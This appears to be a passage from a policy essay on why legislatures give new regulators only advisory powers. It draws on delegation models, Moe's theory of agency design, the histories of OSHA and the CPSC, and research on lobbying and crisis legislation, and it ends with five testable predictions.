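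### Agencies that can't carry out the law

Legislators may withhold powers from an agency because they expect it to use them badly. This is a current concern in Washington. *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026), a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that when agencies can't administer what Congress creates, laws become "merely expressions of intent".

Huber and McCarty model this problem in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*. Their agency misses the policy it aims for by a random amount of up to Ω in either direction, which adds an average of Ω²/6 to everyone's loss. Huber and McCarty don't apply this error to the earlier example with a bias of 0.1, but if we do, delegation is no longer better than advice once Ω is above about 0.35, meaning the agency could miss by more than a third of the whole scale.

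Even then, low capacity favors advice only if the legislature's own rule could take effect without the agency's help. If the same officials would have to enforce that rule, their mistakes would do as much damage as they would under delegation, and delegation would keep its advantage. Huber and McCarty similarly argue that when a legislature considers changing an existing program, errors in carrying it out don't affect the choice if they would be just as large under the old policy.

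Huber and McCarty also argue that officials who can't reliably carry out what they intend may break the law by accident even when they try to comply. Trying to comply therefore protects them less from punishment, which gives them more reason to pursue what they personally want. To get any cooperation, the legislature has to write a looser law. Looser laws are worth less to legislators, so fewer of them pass. Low capacity should therefore lead to fewer new programs, with more freedom for officials in those that exist. This argument wouldn't lead us to expect an agency with a detailed list of duties and no power to compel anyone.

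In support, Huber and McCarty point out that Congress made about 240 changes to the US Code per two-year session in the decade before the civil service reform of 1883, and about 340 in the decade after. By around 1920, when the reform covered 80 percent of federal workers, Congress was making more than 1,300 per session. They don't present this as proof that the reform caused the increase, and much else changed in those years. The figures also measure only how much Congress legislated, not what kinds of powers it granted.

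CAISI's small budget and rapid changes of director look like signs of low capacity. But politicians set an agency's budget, and companies that want a weak regulator can lobby for a small budget as well as for weak powers. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) suggests that low capacity can last even without lobbying, since politicians with weak agencies have little incentive to improve them.

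Looking at agencies that are already competent would be more informative. If lack of capacity is the obstacle, we would expect legislators to give new powers to established agencies with good records, and to advisory offices as their staff grows. If industry opposition is the obstacle, competence won't help much and might even make companies fight harder. The drug bill of the 1930s is slight evidence for opposition or inattention, because the FDA was already established when Congress let the bill wait.

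### Not knowing what rule to write

The standard model assumes that the agency knows the right policy, but with a new technology perhaps nobody does. An agency that knows no more than the legislature would choose 0.5 + b. If its bias b is 0.1, the average loss would be 0.093, slightly worse than if the legislature had guessed for itself, because delegation would add the agency's bias without adding any expertise.

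Delegation can be better than guessing even if the agency knows little. Suppose the agency has a probability q of knowing the right policy and otherwise knows nothing. The legislature's expected loss from delegating is then (1 − q)/12 + b², where b is the agency's bias. This is less than the expected loss from guessing, 1/12, whenever q is above 12b². At a bias of 0.1, delegation is better if the agency has more than a 12 percent chance of knowing the right policy.

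A stronger argument for starting with advice is that the legislature may be able to wait. If the facts will be much clearer in two years, a rule written today could lock in a mistake, and a study could be more useful than any rule. This is a good reason to create an advisory agency, and some people give it sincerely.

A legislature's benefit from an agency's expertise depends on the agency doing the work to acquire it. Gersen describes research suggesting that agencies put the most effort into gathering information when it could change the decision, so officials who expect legislators to ignore their reports have less reason to find things out. He also describes an exception to the ally principle. Officials who disagree with the legislature may be more willing to do the work of becoming experts, so legislators may prefer to delegate to someone who isn't a close ally.

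Sincere uncertainty and industry opposition can both produce a law that calls for "more study", but probably not the same kind of study. Legislators who wanted to learn would set a deadline, pay for the research, and let the agency demand information from companies. They might also include rulemaking power in the same law and have it take effect after the study, perhaps with a cap on how strict the rules can be. Opponents who wanted delay would prefer a study with no deadline, based on whatever companies chose to provide. We could also look at agencies created when the right rule was unclear but no organized industry stood to lose. If those agencies also got only advisory powers, uncertainty would look like a better explanation than lobbying.

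### Fear of what later officials will do

Legislators who trust an agency's present leaders may not trust the next ones. Epstein and O'Halloran explain that correcting the problem later is hard because the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to overturn an agency's decision by statute. New leaders can therefore move policy far from what the legislators intended, as long as at least one of the three prefers the new policy to any alternative the others would accept. An agency that can only advise can't change policy on its own, so this fear gives legislators a reason to withhold binding powers even if no industry is lobbying them.

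But Congress usually deals with the fear in other ways. Of the 257 laws that Epstein and O'Halloran studied, about half put an expiry date on some of the authority they delegated, 79 percent added procedures for making rules, and 26 percent created a way to appeal. Over the whole period, the share of provisions that delegated power stayed fairly constant while the limits on using it increased. Gersen reports the political scientist Craig Volden's finding that state legislators who face more political uncertainty make more use of insulated boards, which later politicians find harder to control. Legislators who worry about future officials seem more inclined to limit how an agency uses its powers, or to protect it from those officials, than to leave it without powers.

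If fear of later officials did explain advisory powers, legislators should withhold binding powers most often when they expect to lose the next election, even from agencies that no industry opposes. If industry opposition is the cause, they should do so most often when the costs of regulation fall heavily on a few companies. It is hard to tell from a law's text which explanation is right, because the same clause can serve either purpose. An expiry date five years away might protect a bill's supporters from a future president they distrust or give the companies another chance to kill the agency, so we have to find out who asked for it.

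## How opponents shape the design of an agency they cannot block

Terry Moe's theory of bureaucracy centers on who asked for each part of an agency's design. In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989), he argued that interest groups have more say in that design than legislators do, and that they rarely want the most effective arrangement. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes that quotes the essay at length, his main point was that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Moe used "structural choice" to mean any decision about an agency's powers, location, leadership, budget, procedures or lifespan.

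Moe thought legislators have little reason to resist the groups. Supervising an agency's whole policy takes a lot of time, and legislators who can control an agency will hear from both sides whenever it does something controversial. They would rather win particular favors for constituents.

A group about to win a new agency still faces two problems. Its opponents may win the next election and take over the agency. The group may also need votes from legislators who sympathize with those opponents to pass the bill. Moe called these problems political uncertainty and political compromise, and he thought both make agencies worse at their jobs.

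### Why supporters tie an agency's hands

Suppose consumer groups have won a product safety agency. If the law lets its officials use their own judgment, a friendly administration can do a great deal with the agency, but a hostile one can appoint people who do nothing. So the groups may prefer to write deadlines and detailed duties into the law, even though this makes the agency less effective under a friendly administration. Say an agency with discretion is worth 100 a year to them under a friendly administration and nothing under a hostile one, while an agency bound by detailed duties is worth 60 under either. They should choose the bound agency if they think the chance of a friendly administration is below 60 percent.

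Moe listed other ways for supporters to protect an agency. They can staff it with professionals, who tend to resist interference, and limit the number of political appointees. They can also give the courts a larger role in its decisions, or place it somewhere safe within the government.

*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* objects that Moe ignored how much political uncertainty varies. For example, a group that is 80 percent sure of friendly administrations should leave the agency free. Rivals who expect to take turns in office might also do better by leaving each other's agencies alone, and the article uses a repeated game to work out when this cooperation can last.

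Supporters' fear of the next government explains advisory powers poorly, as does legislators' fear of later officials, because a hostile official can ignore a duty to give advice at least as easily as a duty to make rules. The compromise with opponents is the more promising part of Moe's theory.

### What opponents ask for

Opponents who can't stop a bill can still demand changes in return for letting it through. In Moe's account, they want politicians to be able to influence the agency, and procedures that let opponents present evidence, appeal and delay. They also ask for "objective" assessments of each decision's likely effects. They don't have to admit that they want the agency to fail, because they can give a respectable reason for nearly any request.

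| Design choice | How it can weaken the agency | An honest reason to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Research in one body, enforcement in another | Enforcers wait for studies they can't order | Scientists may be more candid if they don't also punish people |
| A home in an unsympathetic department | The department's head can shelve the agency's proposals | The department already employs the experts |
| A small budget that Congress renews yearly | The agency relies on companies for data and fears the next budget | Elected politicians should control spending |
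| Heavy procedures | Rules take years, and mainly organized groups can attend every hearing | People should have a say in rules that bind them |
| A high burden of proof | The agency can't act while the evidence is uncertain | Unnecessary rules waste money |
| Early court review | Companies can challenge a rule before it has had any effect | A court can stop an unlawful rule before it does damage |
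| An expiry date | Opponents only have to block the renewal | A failed agency shouldn't last forever |
| No binding powers | Companies can ignore the agency | Nobody may know yet what to require |

An expiry date helps an agency's opponents because of the veto points in American lawmaking. Opponents normally need a new law to abolish an agency, and its supporters can block that law at any stage. If the agency is set to expire, its supporters need a new law to keep it.

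A legislator could agree to several procedural requirements, each as a sensible precaution, without realizing that together they would block most safety rules. If a rule has to survive a study, a cost analysis, a public hearing, a review by another department and a lawsuit, with an 80 percent chance at each stage, it will survive all five only about 33 percent of the time.

The burden of proof can be just as important. Suppose tests show that 60 of 100 products are clearly safe and 10 are clearly dangerous, and leave the other 30 in doubt. If companies have to prove safety, 40 products stay off the market. If the agency has to prove danger, it can stop only 10, even with the same scientists and evidence. Stopping only 10 isn't necessarily wrong, since many of the doubtful products may be harmless.

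All the tools in the table reduce the chance that an agency will force a company to do something. Removing the agency's binding powers reduces that chance to zero, which is why an advisory agency is at the far end of the list. It also saves opponents work, because they don't have to appeal recommendations, whereas companies facing an agency with binding powers and heavy procedures still have to attend hearings and bring lawsuits year after year.

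Supporters might have good reasons to accept such a deal. Suppose an advisory agency is worth 10 to them and a binding one 100, and they think refusing the deal would leave them a 20 percent chance of getting the binding one later. If accepting would cut that chance to 15 percent, they lose 5 in expectation and gain 10, so they should accept. If it would cut the chance to 5 percent, they lose 15 and should refuse. But if their chance was already below 10 percent, they should accept even if doing so would eliminate it, because they would lose less than 10 in expectation. Before a disaster, their chance may often be that low.

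Opponents can also weaken an agency that only gives advice. From 1911, the physician Alice Hamilton investigated lead poisoning for the federal Bureau of Labor. She could run her research as she chose but had no right to enter a factory, so she had to persuade the owners to let her in. CAISI is in much the same position with AI developers. An agency that can't publish freely is weaker still, and even agencies with binding powers can face limits on access or publishing.

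### Workplace safety

Moe's main cases were three agencies from the early 1970s: the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and the Environmental Protection Agency. They are evidence that opponents bargain over an agency's design, but not that the bargaining usually produces an advisory agency, because all three got binding powers.

*The Job Safety Law of 1970*, MacLaury's Labor Department history, describes the simpler plan that President Johnson sent to Congress in January 1968. The Secretary of Labor would set and enforce safety standards for 50 million workers. Inspectors could enter workplaces without warning, and employers who broke the rules could face fines or jail. Unions supported the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce led a campaign against the Secretary's broad powers. The department then damaged its case by publishing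 gory accident photographs, many of which turned out to be 20 to 30 years old. Johnson decided not to run again, and the bill never came to a vote.

President Nixon proposed a different version in 1969. It gave the Labor Department less power, relied more on the states, and left final decisions on enforcement to a commission appointed by the president. Donnelly (1982), in *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, points out that business representatives had suggested all of these changes earlier.

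The law that Nixon signed in December 1970 established three agencies, according to OSHA's history. OSHA, inside the Labor Department, sets and enforces standards. A research institute, which Congress put in the health department, studies hazards and recommends standards. An independent review commission hears appeals from employers. OSHA therefore depends on research from an institute it doesn't control and has to defend its citations before a separate body.

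Moe blamed business for this "ingeniously fragmented" arrangement, but he also blamed labor for forcing duties on the agency because it feared later governments. For example, the law required OSHA to adopt existing consensus standards within two years, though industry groups had written them as voluntary guidance. OSHA adopted thousands of them almost at once, and critics mocked the trivial ones.

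The evidence that business caused the fragmentation is stronger for the review commission than for the research institute. Business had asked for a separate commission before Nixon's bill appeared. The research might have ended up in the health department even without business lobbying, because that department's Public Health Service had been studying industrial disease since 1914, and the health and labor departments had deadlocked in 1966 over which of them should run a national program. Business also didn't get most of what it wanted. According to EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety*, the final law largely followed the more liberal Senate bill.

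It is less clear what prompted the bill in the absence of a disaster. The injury rate fell from 3,028 per 100,000 workers in 1960 to 2,945 in 1967. Press coverage came too late to explain the bill. Donnelly found seven articles on the subject in the New York Times in 1967, when government lawyers were drafting the bill, and 53 in 1968, after it had reached Congress.

Donnelly credits protests by ordinary union members at a time when both parties badly needed their votes. In July 1966, for example, 9,000 workers walked out of three Ford plants in Cleveland, where most of the 200 unsettled grievances were about safety and health. He thinks union leaders had shown little interest in safety until then. He takes it as a sign of their indifference that safety hazards caused no more than 1.6 percent of strikes in any year of the 1960s. But this could equally mean that most members cared more about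 other things, which would weaken his explanation.

A slow disaster also preceded OSHA. In 1967 the public learned that almost a hundred uranium miners had died of lung cancer since the 1940s. The Federal Radiation Council, a body of agency representatives that advised the president, met that May and deadlocked over a safety standard. The next day the Secretary of Labor imposed the stricter proposal under a law on government contracts. *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (MacLaury, 1998) calls the deaths a catalyst for the later legislation. OSHA is therefore not a pure example of a strong agency created without a disaster, though Donnelly's count suggests that the deaths influenced officials more than the press.

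### Consumer products

Supporters of the CPSC had no single disaster to point to, so they relied on estimates of injuries and deaths. A temporary National Commission on Product Safety estimated that incidents involving consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record gives these figures and the commission's recommendation that an independent agency administer a general product safety law. Ralph Nader and other consumer campaigners provided much of the political pressure. The commission could only advise, but Congress created the agency in 1972, two years after the commission's final report.

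Much of the fight was over where to put product safety regulation. The Nixon administration wanted to keep it inside the health department, while consumer groups wanted an independent commission because they expected the department to neglect the work. The Senate passed a version that would also have moved the FDA's safety work to the new agency. Drug companies lobbied the House to leave the FDA where it was, and it stayed there.

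The consumer groups got their independent commission, with broad powers. Kelman (1974) explains in *Regulation by the numbers* that earlier laws covered a few products, such as flammable fabrics and refrigerator doors, while the new one applied to every consumer product that no other law covered. The court opinion in *Boyle v. Trump* lists the commission's powers to set safety standards, issue subpoenas and sue companies.

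The procedures were less favorable. The commission had to invite outsiders, known as offerors, to draft its standards. A trade association could volunteer to write the rule for its own members. Consumer groups could volunteer too, and the commission could pay part of their costs. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that the three standards issued by June 1977 had taken an average of 834 days, far longer than the law intended. GAO also blamed the commission for giving offerors too little guidance, evaluating their drafts slowly and collecting too little information on injuries, so the design can't explain all of the delay.

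The same law limited the commission's use of publicity. Section 6 of U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) originally required the commission to give a manufacturer 30 days' notice before releasing information that identified its product. This protects companies from false accusations, but it can delay a warning about a dangerous product. Moe concluded that the commission's structure had been "a means of political attack and defense" throughout its life.

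### Procedures that favor chosen groups

In Moe's account, opponents use procedures to make an agency fail, but legislators who want an agency to succeed may use the same procedures to keep it loyal. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made this argument in a 1987 article and developed it in a second article in 1989. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, the 1989 article, starts from the obstacle Epstein and O'Halloran described, that the House, the Senate and the president must all agree on any correction. It shows that even a correction all three want may not restore the original policy.

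Suppose the strictness of a safety policy runs from 0 to 10. The House wants 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and they agree on a law that sets it at 5. If the agency then moves the policy to 7, the president will veto any attempt to move it back. If the agency moves it to 10, all three will want it lowered, but the president will accept only a level above 6, because anything below that is further from 8 than 10 is. They will settle somewhere between 6 and 8. They can't return to 5, even though none of them has changed their mind and they all noticed the agency's move immediately.

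This makes it worth preventing the problem in advance. Legislators often can't write the right policy into the law because they don't know what it will be, but they know which groups they want it to help. So they design procedures that give those groups an advantage, which McCubbins and colleagues call stacking the deck. They can let the groups supply the agency's information, or set the burden of proof in their favor. When McCubbins and colleagues were writing, a drug company had to prove its product safe, while the government had to prove a chemical dangerous. An agency also depends less on industry if it can pay for its own research and help poorly organized groups take part in its hearings.

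Favored groups also save legislators the trouble of watching the agency by complaining when it does something they dislike. Slow procedures give legislators time to respond before the policy changes and gains defenders. McCubbins and colleagues therefore think Congress often wants delay, even though official reports keep criticizing it. They also expect the agency to adjust as the favored groups' wishes change, without a new law.

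Moe's "The Politics of Structural Choice" (1990) argues against their 1987 article, according to another page of Wikisum notes. In his later essay *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe agrees that the winners cooperate with each other and with the officials who will carry out the law, but he objects that this account neglects the losers. A company that dislikes a private contract can refuse to sign it, but it can't opt out of a regulator's authority.

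The two theories can explain the same weak agency differently. If McCubbins and colleagues are right, an agency that depends on industry data may be doing what its creators wanted, because industry was one of the groups they meant to favor. In Moe's theory, the agency's supporters wanted something stronger and had to compromise. Moe's explanation looks better if the supporters resisted the dependence on industry data and accepted it only to get the bill passed.

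### What presidents want

Presidents have their own reasons to care about an agency's structure. Moe thought the public holds them responsible for how the whole government performs, which makes them harder for special interests to win over and more eager to control the bureaucracy. They want a coherent organization with clear lines of command. *Presidents and the Politics of Structure* (Moe and Scott A. Wilson, 1994) treats the presidency as a powerful institution in its own right. A president can often change how an agency works with a single order, while Congress has to assemble a majority to reverse it.

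A president may therefore agree with an agency's opponents about its design despite disagreeing with them about its purpose. Both may want to put the agency inside a department and let the president dismiss its head, because this helps the president manage it and gives the opponents somebody to lobby. A president who wants a strong agency can end up supporting a structure that lets the next president weaken it easily.

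Congress gave CPSC commissioners fixed terms and allowed the president to remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the five commissioners without citing either cause. After another resigned, National Law Review reported, the acting chairman was the only one left, though the commission could keep working by delegating authority to its staff. Trumka's *Stripping Agency Independence Has Condemned Americans to Death* argues that the loss of independence will lead to deaths. Trumka was one of the dismissed commissioners, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account fits Moe's view that presidents will keep trying to bring agencies under their control.

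### How much the design explains

Like Wilson's scheme, Moe's theory is easy to fit to events afterwards. We can always explain a rigid procedure by saying its supporters feared the next election, or a slow one by saying its opponents asked for it. But some procedures exist because people thought they would produce better decisions. In *CPSC Commissioners Debate Regulatory Reform* (Mohorovic and Adler, 2017), Adler calls his colleague's proposals for more analysis a recipe for "paralysis by analysis", and Mohorovic replies that regulators should rely on data instead of impulse. Both positions are reasonable, and we can't infer either man's motives from the proposals.

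One way to test whether a company sincerely believes in careful cost analysis is to see whether it also asks for the analysis when a rule would help it by burdening its competitors. If the company wants it only for rules that burden itself, Moe's explanation is more convincing.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter raises a different problem for theories that start from an agency's legal design. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he argued that some American officials of the early 1900s built such strong reputations and varied alliances that politicians found it hard to refuse them. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the Agriculture Department, tested common food preservatives on volunteers whom newspapers called the "poison squad". He campaigned with women's clubs and others for a food and drug law, and the 1906 act gave his bureau a part in enforcing it. In *Reputation and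 Power* (2010), Carpenter argued that much of the FDA's influence over drug companies comes from its reputation, which can change what companies do before the agency issues an order.

Opponents therefore can't fully control what an agency becomes by choosing its original powers, but they can make it harder for the agency to earn a reputation. Wiley needed money for his experiments and the freedom to publicize them, and he ran his bureau for almost thirty years. CAISI has had a tiny budget, frequent changes of director and no recent publications, which would make his example much harder to follow.

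There is also little evidence about how much structure affects what agencies do. Berry and Gersen explain in *Agency Design and Political Control* that a single agency usually keeps the same structure for its whole life, so studying it can't show what a different structure would have done. Comparing agencies is also hard, because nobody has a good scale for comparing a pollution rule with a decision about a merger. So they studied how agencies distribute federal money among congressional districts, and found that agencies with more political appointees in senior positions respond more to politics when they do this. The result supports the idea that structure matters, but distributing money is very different from regulating safety, and the study covers only one of the many features that groups fight over.

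Moe's *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy (2012)* argues that research on bureaucracy took a wrong turn when technical questions came to dominate it and pushed aside basic features of bureaucratic politics. Better models wouldn't settle how much a review commission or an offeror process weakens an agency, since that depends partly on how people use the commission or process.

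## What public attention changes in the bargaining

Bargaining over a new agency mostly involves company lobbyists, campaigners, officials and a few legislators. Voters usually learn about the result later, if at all. After a disaster, many voters follow the bargaining as it happens, which changes what each side can get.

### What a disaster does

Before a disaster, the people whom a safety law would save don't know who they are, but afterwards the victims are known and their relatives can testify. This makes organizing easier, though the families still get a much smaller return on campaigning than firms do. In the invented example from earlier, the safety law would cost five firms $200 million each, and a $5 million campaign changes its chance of passage by ten percentage points. Suppose a disaster leaves 1,000 families who would each value the law at $1 million. If they split the cost of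 a campaign, each family pays $5,000 and raises the law's chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth $100 to that family. That return of two cents on the dollar is 50,000 times what a member of the public would get before the disaster, but a firm that pays for a whole campaign still gets $4 for every dollar.

Many relatives act out of grief and anger, even though the return alone wouldn't justify the effort. A policy entrepreneur can also find 1,000 families and bring some of them to a hearing, which is much harder to do with 100 million people who each have $20 at stake.

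Public attention makes siding with the industry politically riskier for legislators. Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* describes how, in a financial crisis, the press demands action and suggests that delay is prolonging the suffering, and a legislator who wants to be reelected finds "doing something" easier to explain than waiting. In the condition s/48 > k, this pressure can raise s, the weight on getting the policy right, and lower k, the political penalty for granting binding powers.

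A disaster can also draw the attention of a Congress that was busy with other things. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three "streams" that mostly run separately: problems, policy proposals, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A proposal gets onto the agenda when somebody joins the streams during a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call an often fleeting opportunity. The drug bill of the 1930s fits, since the proposal was ready before the elixir drew attention to the problem. Kingdon's scheme may also explain Birkland's finding that only some disasters change the agenda. There may be no proposal ready, or the people in power may dislike the one there is.

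Finally, a disaster shifts the burden of proof from a regulator's supporters to its opponents. Before it, supporters must show that the danger is real and that a rule would reduce it. Afterwards, opponents must explain why the rule wouldn't have saved the people who died, or why it would cost too much even if it had. They may be right, but it is an uncomfortable argument to make in front of the victims' relatives. Legislators can then place a legal burden of proof on companies, as they did in the 1938 drug law.

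### Quiet politics

Public attention also varies when there is no disaster. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, along with the much more public fight over executive pay. Organized managers generally got the rules they wanted when voters weren't paying attention, but their influence shrank as the public cared more. Culpepper attributes that influence more to skilled lobbying and legislators' deference to managers' expertise than to campaign donations.

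*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, quotes his definition of an issue's salience as its importance to the average voter "relative to other political issues". An issue can therefore lose salience without anyone solving it, because voters have started to worry about a war or a recession.

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) explains how companies gain influence through expertise. Governments refer obscure questions to committees of experts, many of whom are managers or company appointees. Outsiders are unlikely to object unless the companies disagree among themselves. News coverage can disrupt this arrangement, because politicians respond to voters when they think voters are watching. Companies may have an especially large advantage with a new technology, since they may employ most of the people who understand it.

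But companies can win in public too. Swiss business groups lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, then helped to defeat an inheritance tax by persuading the press that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. Heinrich argues in *Beyond formal politics* that companies also try to influence which issues get attention. Attention is therefore partly a result of the bargaining, which makes its effect on the outcome harder to measure.

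Attention may matter most when it divides an industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, once it was clear that the British government would impose structural reforms on the large banks, each bank began to worry about its own structure and stopped defending their common interests. Culpepper suggests that governments can then play companies off against one another. This depends on a credible threat, because if the banks had thought they could stop the reforms altogether, they would have had more reason to stay together.

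### How often the richer side wins

Culpepper's cases are few, and stories about lobbying tend to be about the times it worked. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this problem by randomly sampling organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the busiest. They asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four years.

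| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

The status quo usually survived. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47 percent of the time. Neither rate is distinguishable from chance. Baumgartner and colleagues think this is partly because rich groups provoke other rich groups to organize against them. Rich and poor groups also often work together. Telephone companies recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to campaign against a tax on phone calls.

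One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 issues. The richer side won on six of the seven issues where it defended the status quo, and got some change on five of the twelve where it wanted change. In a statistical model that controlled for other factors, raising the defenders' resource advantage from the 20th percentile to the 80th increased their chance of keeping the policy for two years from 76 to 94 percent. The same increase for challengers raised their chance of getting some change from 17 to 32 percent, and after four years the effect was no longer detectable.

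This finding is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that money buys weak agencies. If companies could buy whatever policy they liked, the richer side would win much more than half the time. But a company that wants to avoid regulation is usually defending the status quo. When no regulator exists, it will probably win even if it spends little. We therefore can't learn from the study how much an industry gains by having no regulator to begin with. The sample also couldn't include dangers that no organization was lobbying about, such as many harms that haven't happened yet.

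The study also has a result that fits poorly with the idea that new regulators are usually weak compromises. Baumgartner and colleagues counted a change as modest when it was fairly small and usually gave its supporters only part of what they wanted. Creating an advisory agency instead of a strict regulator would probably count as modest. Yet after four years, modest changes were less than half as common as significant ones. This doesn't refute Moe, because the sample covers spending, trade and many other issues as well as regulation. But it suggests that legislators compromise less often than his theory might lead us to expect, and that many bills for strong regulators fail.

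Baumgartner and colleagues found no statistically significant link between attention and policy change either, though their data don't rule one out. Policy changed within four years on 19 of the 34 issues with high or very high attention, and on 21 of the other 64. But grouping the categories after seeing the results can easily produce a pattern that is due to chance. Journalists may also pay more attention to an issue when they expect policy to change.

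In any case, this is a poor test of Culpepper's theory, because business sometimes wants change. Many companies lobbied for permanent normal trade relations with China, and Congress granted them amid heavy publicity. To test the theory, we would need to know whether companies lost more often as attention rose. The study's closest evidence is its breakdown of results by opponent. Business won nine of eleven disputes with labor unions, but only nine of sixteen against coalitions that included citizen groups.

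### Attention without a disaster

Scandals, near misses, elections and campaigns can draw attention to an issue. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that even a newly appointed judge or an argument between the parties can set off the politics stream. Several of the earlier cases drew this kind of attention. Nader embarrassed legislators with a scorecard, and the workplace safety law owed a good deal to union members whose votes both parties wanted.

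Elections, near misses and scandals can draw public attention, but they don't have all the effects of a disaster. An election can make siding with an industry politically riskier, but it doesn't produce victims who can testify or a cause that investigators can identify. A near miss shows that something can go wrong, but opponents of a new regulator can reply that the safeguards worked. A scandal may have victims, but voters may conclude that only one company behaved badly. Supporters of a new regulator would then have the public's attention but still have to prove that the danger extends beyond that company.

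Public attention can also fade before Congress acts. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the first two years of the study and continued after them. Companies can usually keep lobbying longer than the public stays interested, and a bill can be blocked at many points.

A president can act faster. In the model of defenders' success, the status quo had an 88 percent chance of lasting two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was. The estimate rests on only twelve issues where the administration wanted change, and presidents may choose issues on which they expect to win, so the true effect could be smaller.

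Two of the issues show how presidents can get around Congress. Campaigners with fewer resources than the drug companies wanted to allow generic versions of AIDS drugs in Africa. Congress dropped a provision to allow this from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. In 1997 the Interior Department's top lawyer reinterpreted an 1872 mining law to allow only one ore-processing site per claim. The industry tried to get Congress to undo this but won only an exemption for one large mine. After a new president took office in 2001, his appointees withdrew the interpretation.

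An administration can use an old statute to impose a binding restriction quickly, without creating an agency. The next administration can remove the restriction just as quickly, which gives supporters a reason to keep asking for a new law.

### Laws made in a hurry

Even if disasters produce strong regulators, Romano thinks that in finance they often don't produce good ones. After a crash, legislators feel they must act before anybody understands what went wrong, so they adopt existing proposals, often designed for other problems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, required independent audit committees and restricted the other services that auditors could sell. Romano argues that academic research gave little reason to think these measures would prevent audit failures.

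The mistakes are then hard to correct, for the same reason the law was hard to pass. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's auditing requirements. Romano proposes making crisis laws expire unless Congress reviews and renews them, and letting regulators waive rules and run small experiments.

Romano also suggests that one reason legislators delegate after a crisis is that they get credit for acting and can blame the agency if the policy fails. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the 2008 crisis, required 400 rules and 87 studies. By the Act's first anniversary, regulators had missed 104 rulemaking deadlines. If Romano's explanation is right, binding powers after a disaster aren't always a sign that legislators want the agency to succeed.

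Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, accepts that financial reforms tend to follow crashes, but explains it differently. Investors are what Olson called a latent group, scattered and badly organized, and a crisis gives a political entrepreneur a rare chance to organize them. Waiting for calm would therefore mean getting no reform. Coffee worries more about what happens once attention fades, when agencies implement the law halfheartedly and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually trims it. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee (2018) still thought that Dodd-Frank contained important reforms despite its faults.

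The two accounts seem to conflict, since Romano says that crisis laws are too hard to change and Coffee says that they weaken over time. Both could be true if the text of a law survives while its enforcement weakens. For example, Dodd-Frank expressly authorized a rule on shareholders' access to company ballots, but a court struck down the SEC's rule because its cost-benefit analysis was inadequate. The SEC kept its statutory power but couldn't use it in that form. This fits Moe's account of how opponents use procedural requirements to limit an agency.

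The main disagreement is about whether the later weakening mostly repairs mistakes or mostly serves the industry. We could check whether the provisions weakened first are the ones that independent experts consider badly designed or the ones that cost companies the most. Weakening isn't inevitable. *After Dodd-Frank* argues that the politics of carrying out a reform matters as much as the politics of passing it, and that small advocacy groups and expertise made a difference in American finance.

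If Coffee is right, Romano's remedy has a drawback, because a law that expires in five years would come up for renewal after most voters had stopped paying attention, when the industry is strongest. Preparing better proposals in advance seems safer. After the elixir, Congress already had a drug bill to strengthen, so it didn't have to invent one in a few weeks. This is one of the better arguments for creating an advisory agency before a disaster. The agency can work out what a good rule would look like while there is time to think, provided it can get the information and publish what it finds.

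### Five predictions

The theories lead to five predictions. Some come straight from the literature, and others take it a step further.

1. When few voters are paying attention and an industry is united against binding powers, a new agency will get advisory powers, if it comes into existence at all. Culpepper's work supports the idea that companies get their way in quiet conditions. The further step, that they will tolerate an advisory agency, is an inference from how little such an agency costs them. Several binding regulators created quietly over the objections of a united industry would count against it.

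2. When a bill does pass, supporters will win the agency's existence and opponents will win much of its design. This is Moe's theory, and testing it requires evidence about who asked for which clause. The shortage of modest changes in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample is a reason for some doubt.

3. Binding powers can come without a disaster when the industry splits or fears something worse. The part about splits comes from Leone's work on unequal costs and from Culpepper's discussion of the British banks. The part about fear is an inference: a company that expects fifty strict state laws may accept one federal regulator. We have to identify the split or the threat before the vote, or the prediction will fit any outcome.

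4. An industry's money will buy less as attention rises. Culpepper found this for business influence in general and thinks that money is not its main source, so applying it to spending is an inference. Baumgartner and colleagues found that money had little effect overall, but they didn't report whether the effect shrank on prominent issues. The 2026 midterms are one place to look.

5. When attention rises suddenly, executives will restrict products under existing statutes before legislatures build new agencies. No source here states this as a general rule. It is an inference from Moe's point that a president can act with a single order, and from cases like the mining law and the uranium standard of 1967. It would be wrong if legislatures usually moved first, or if executives usually waited for new powers even when an old law would do.

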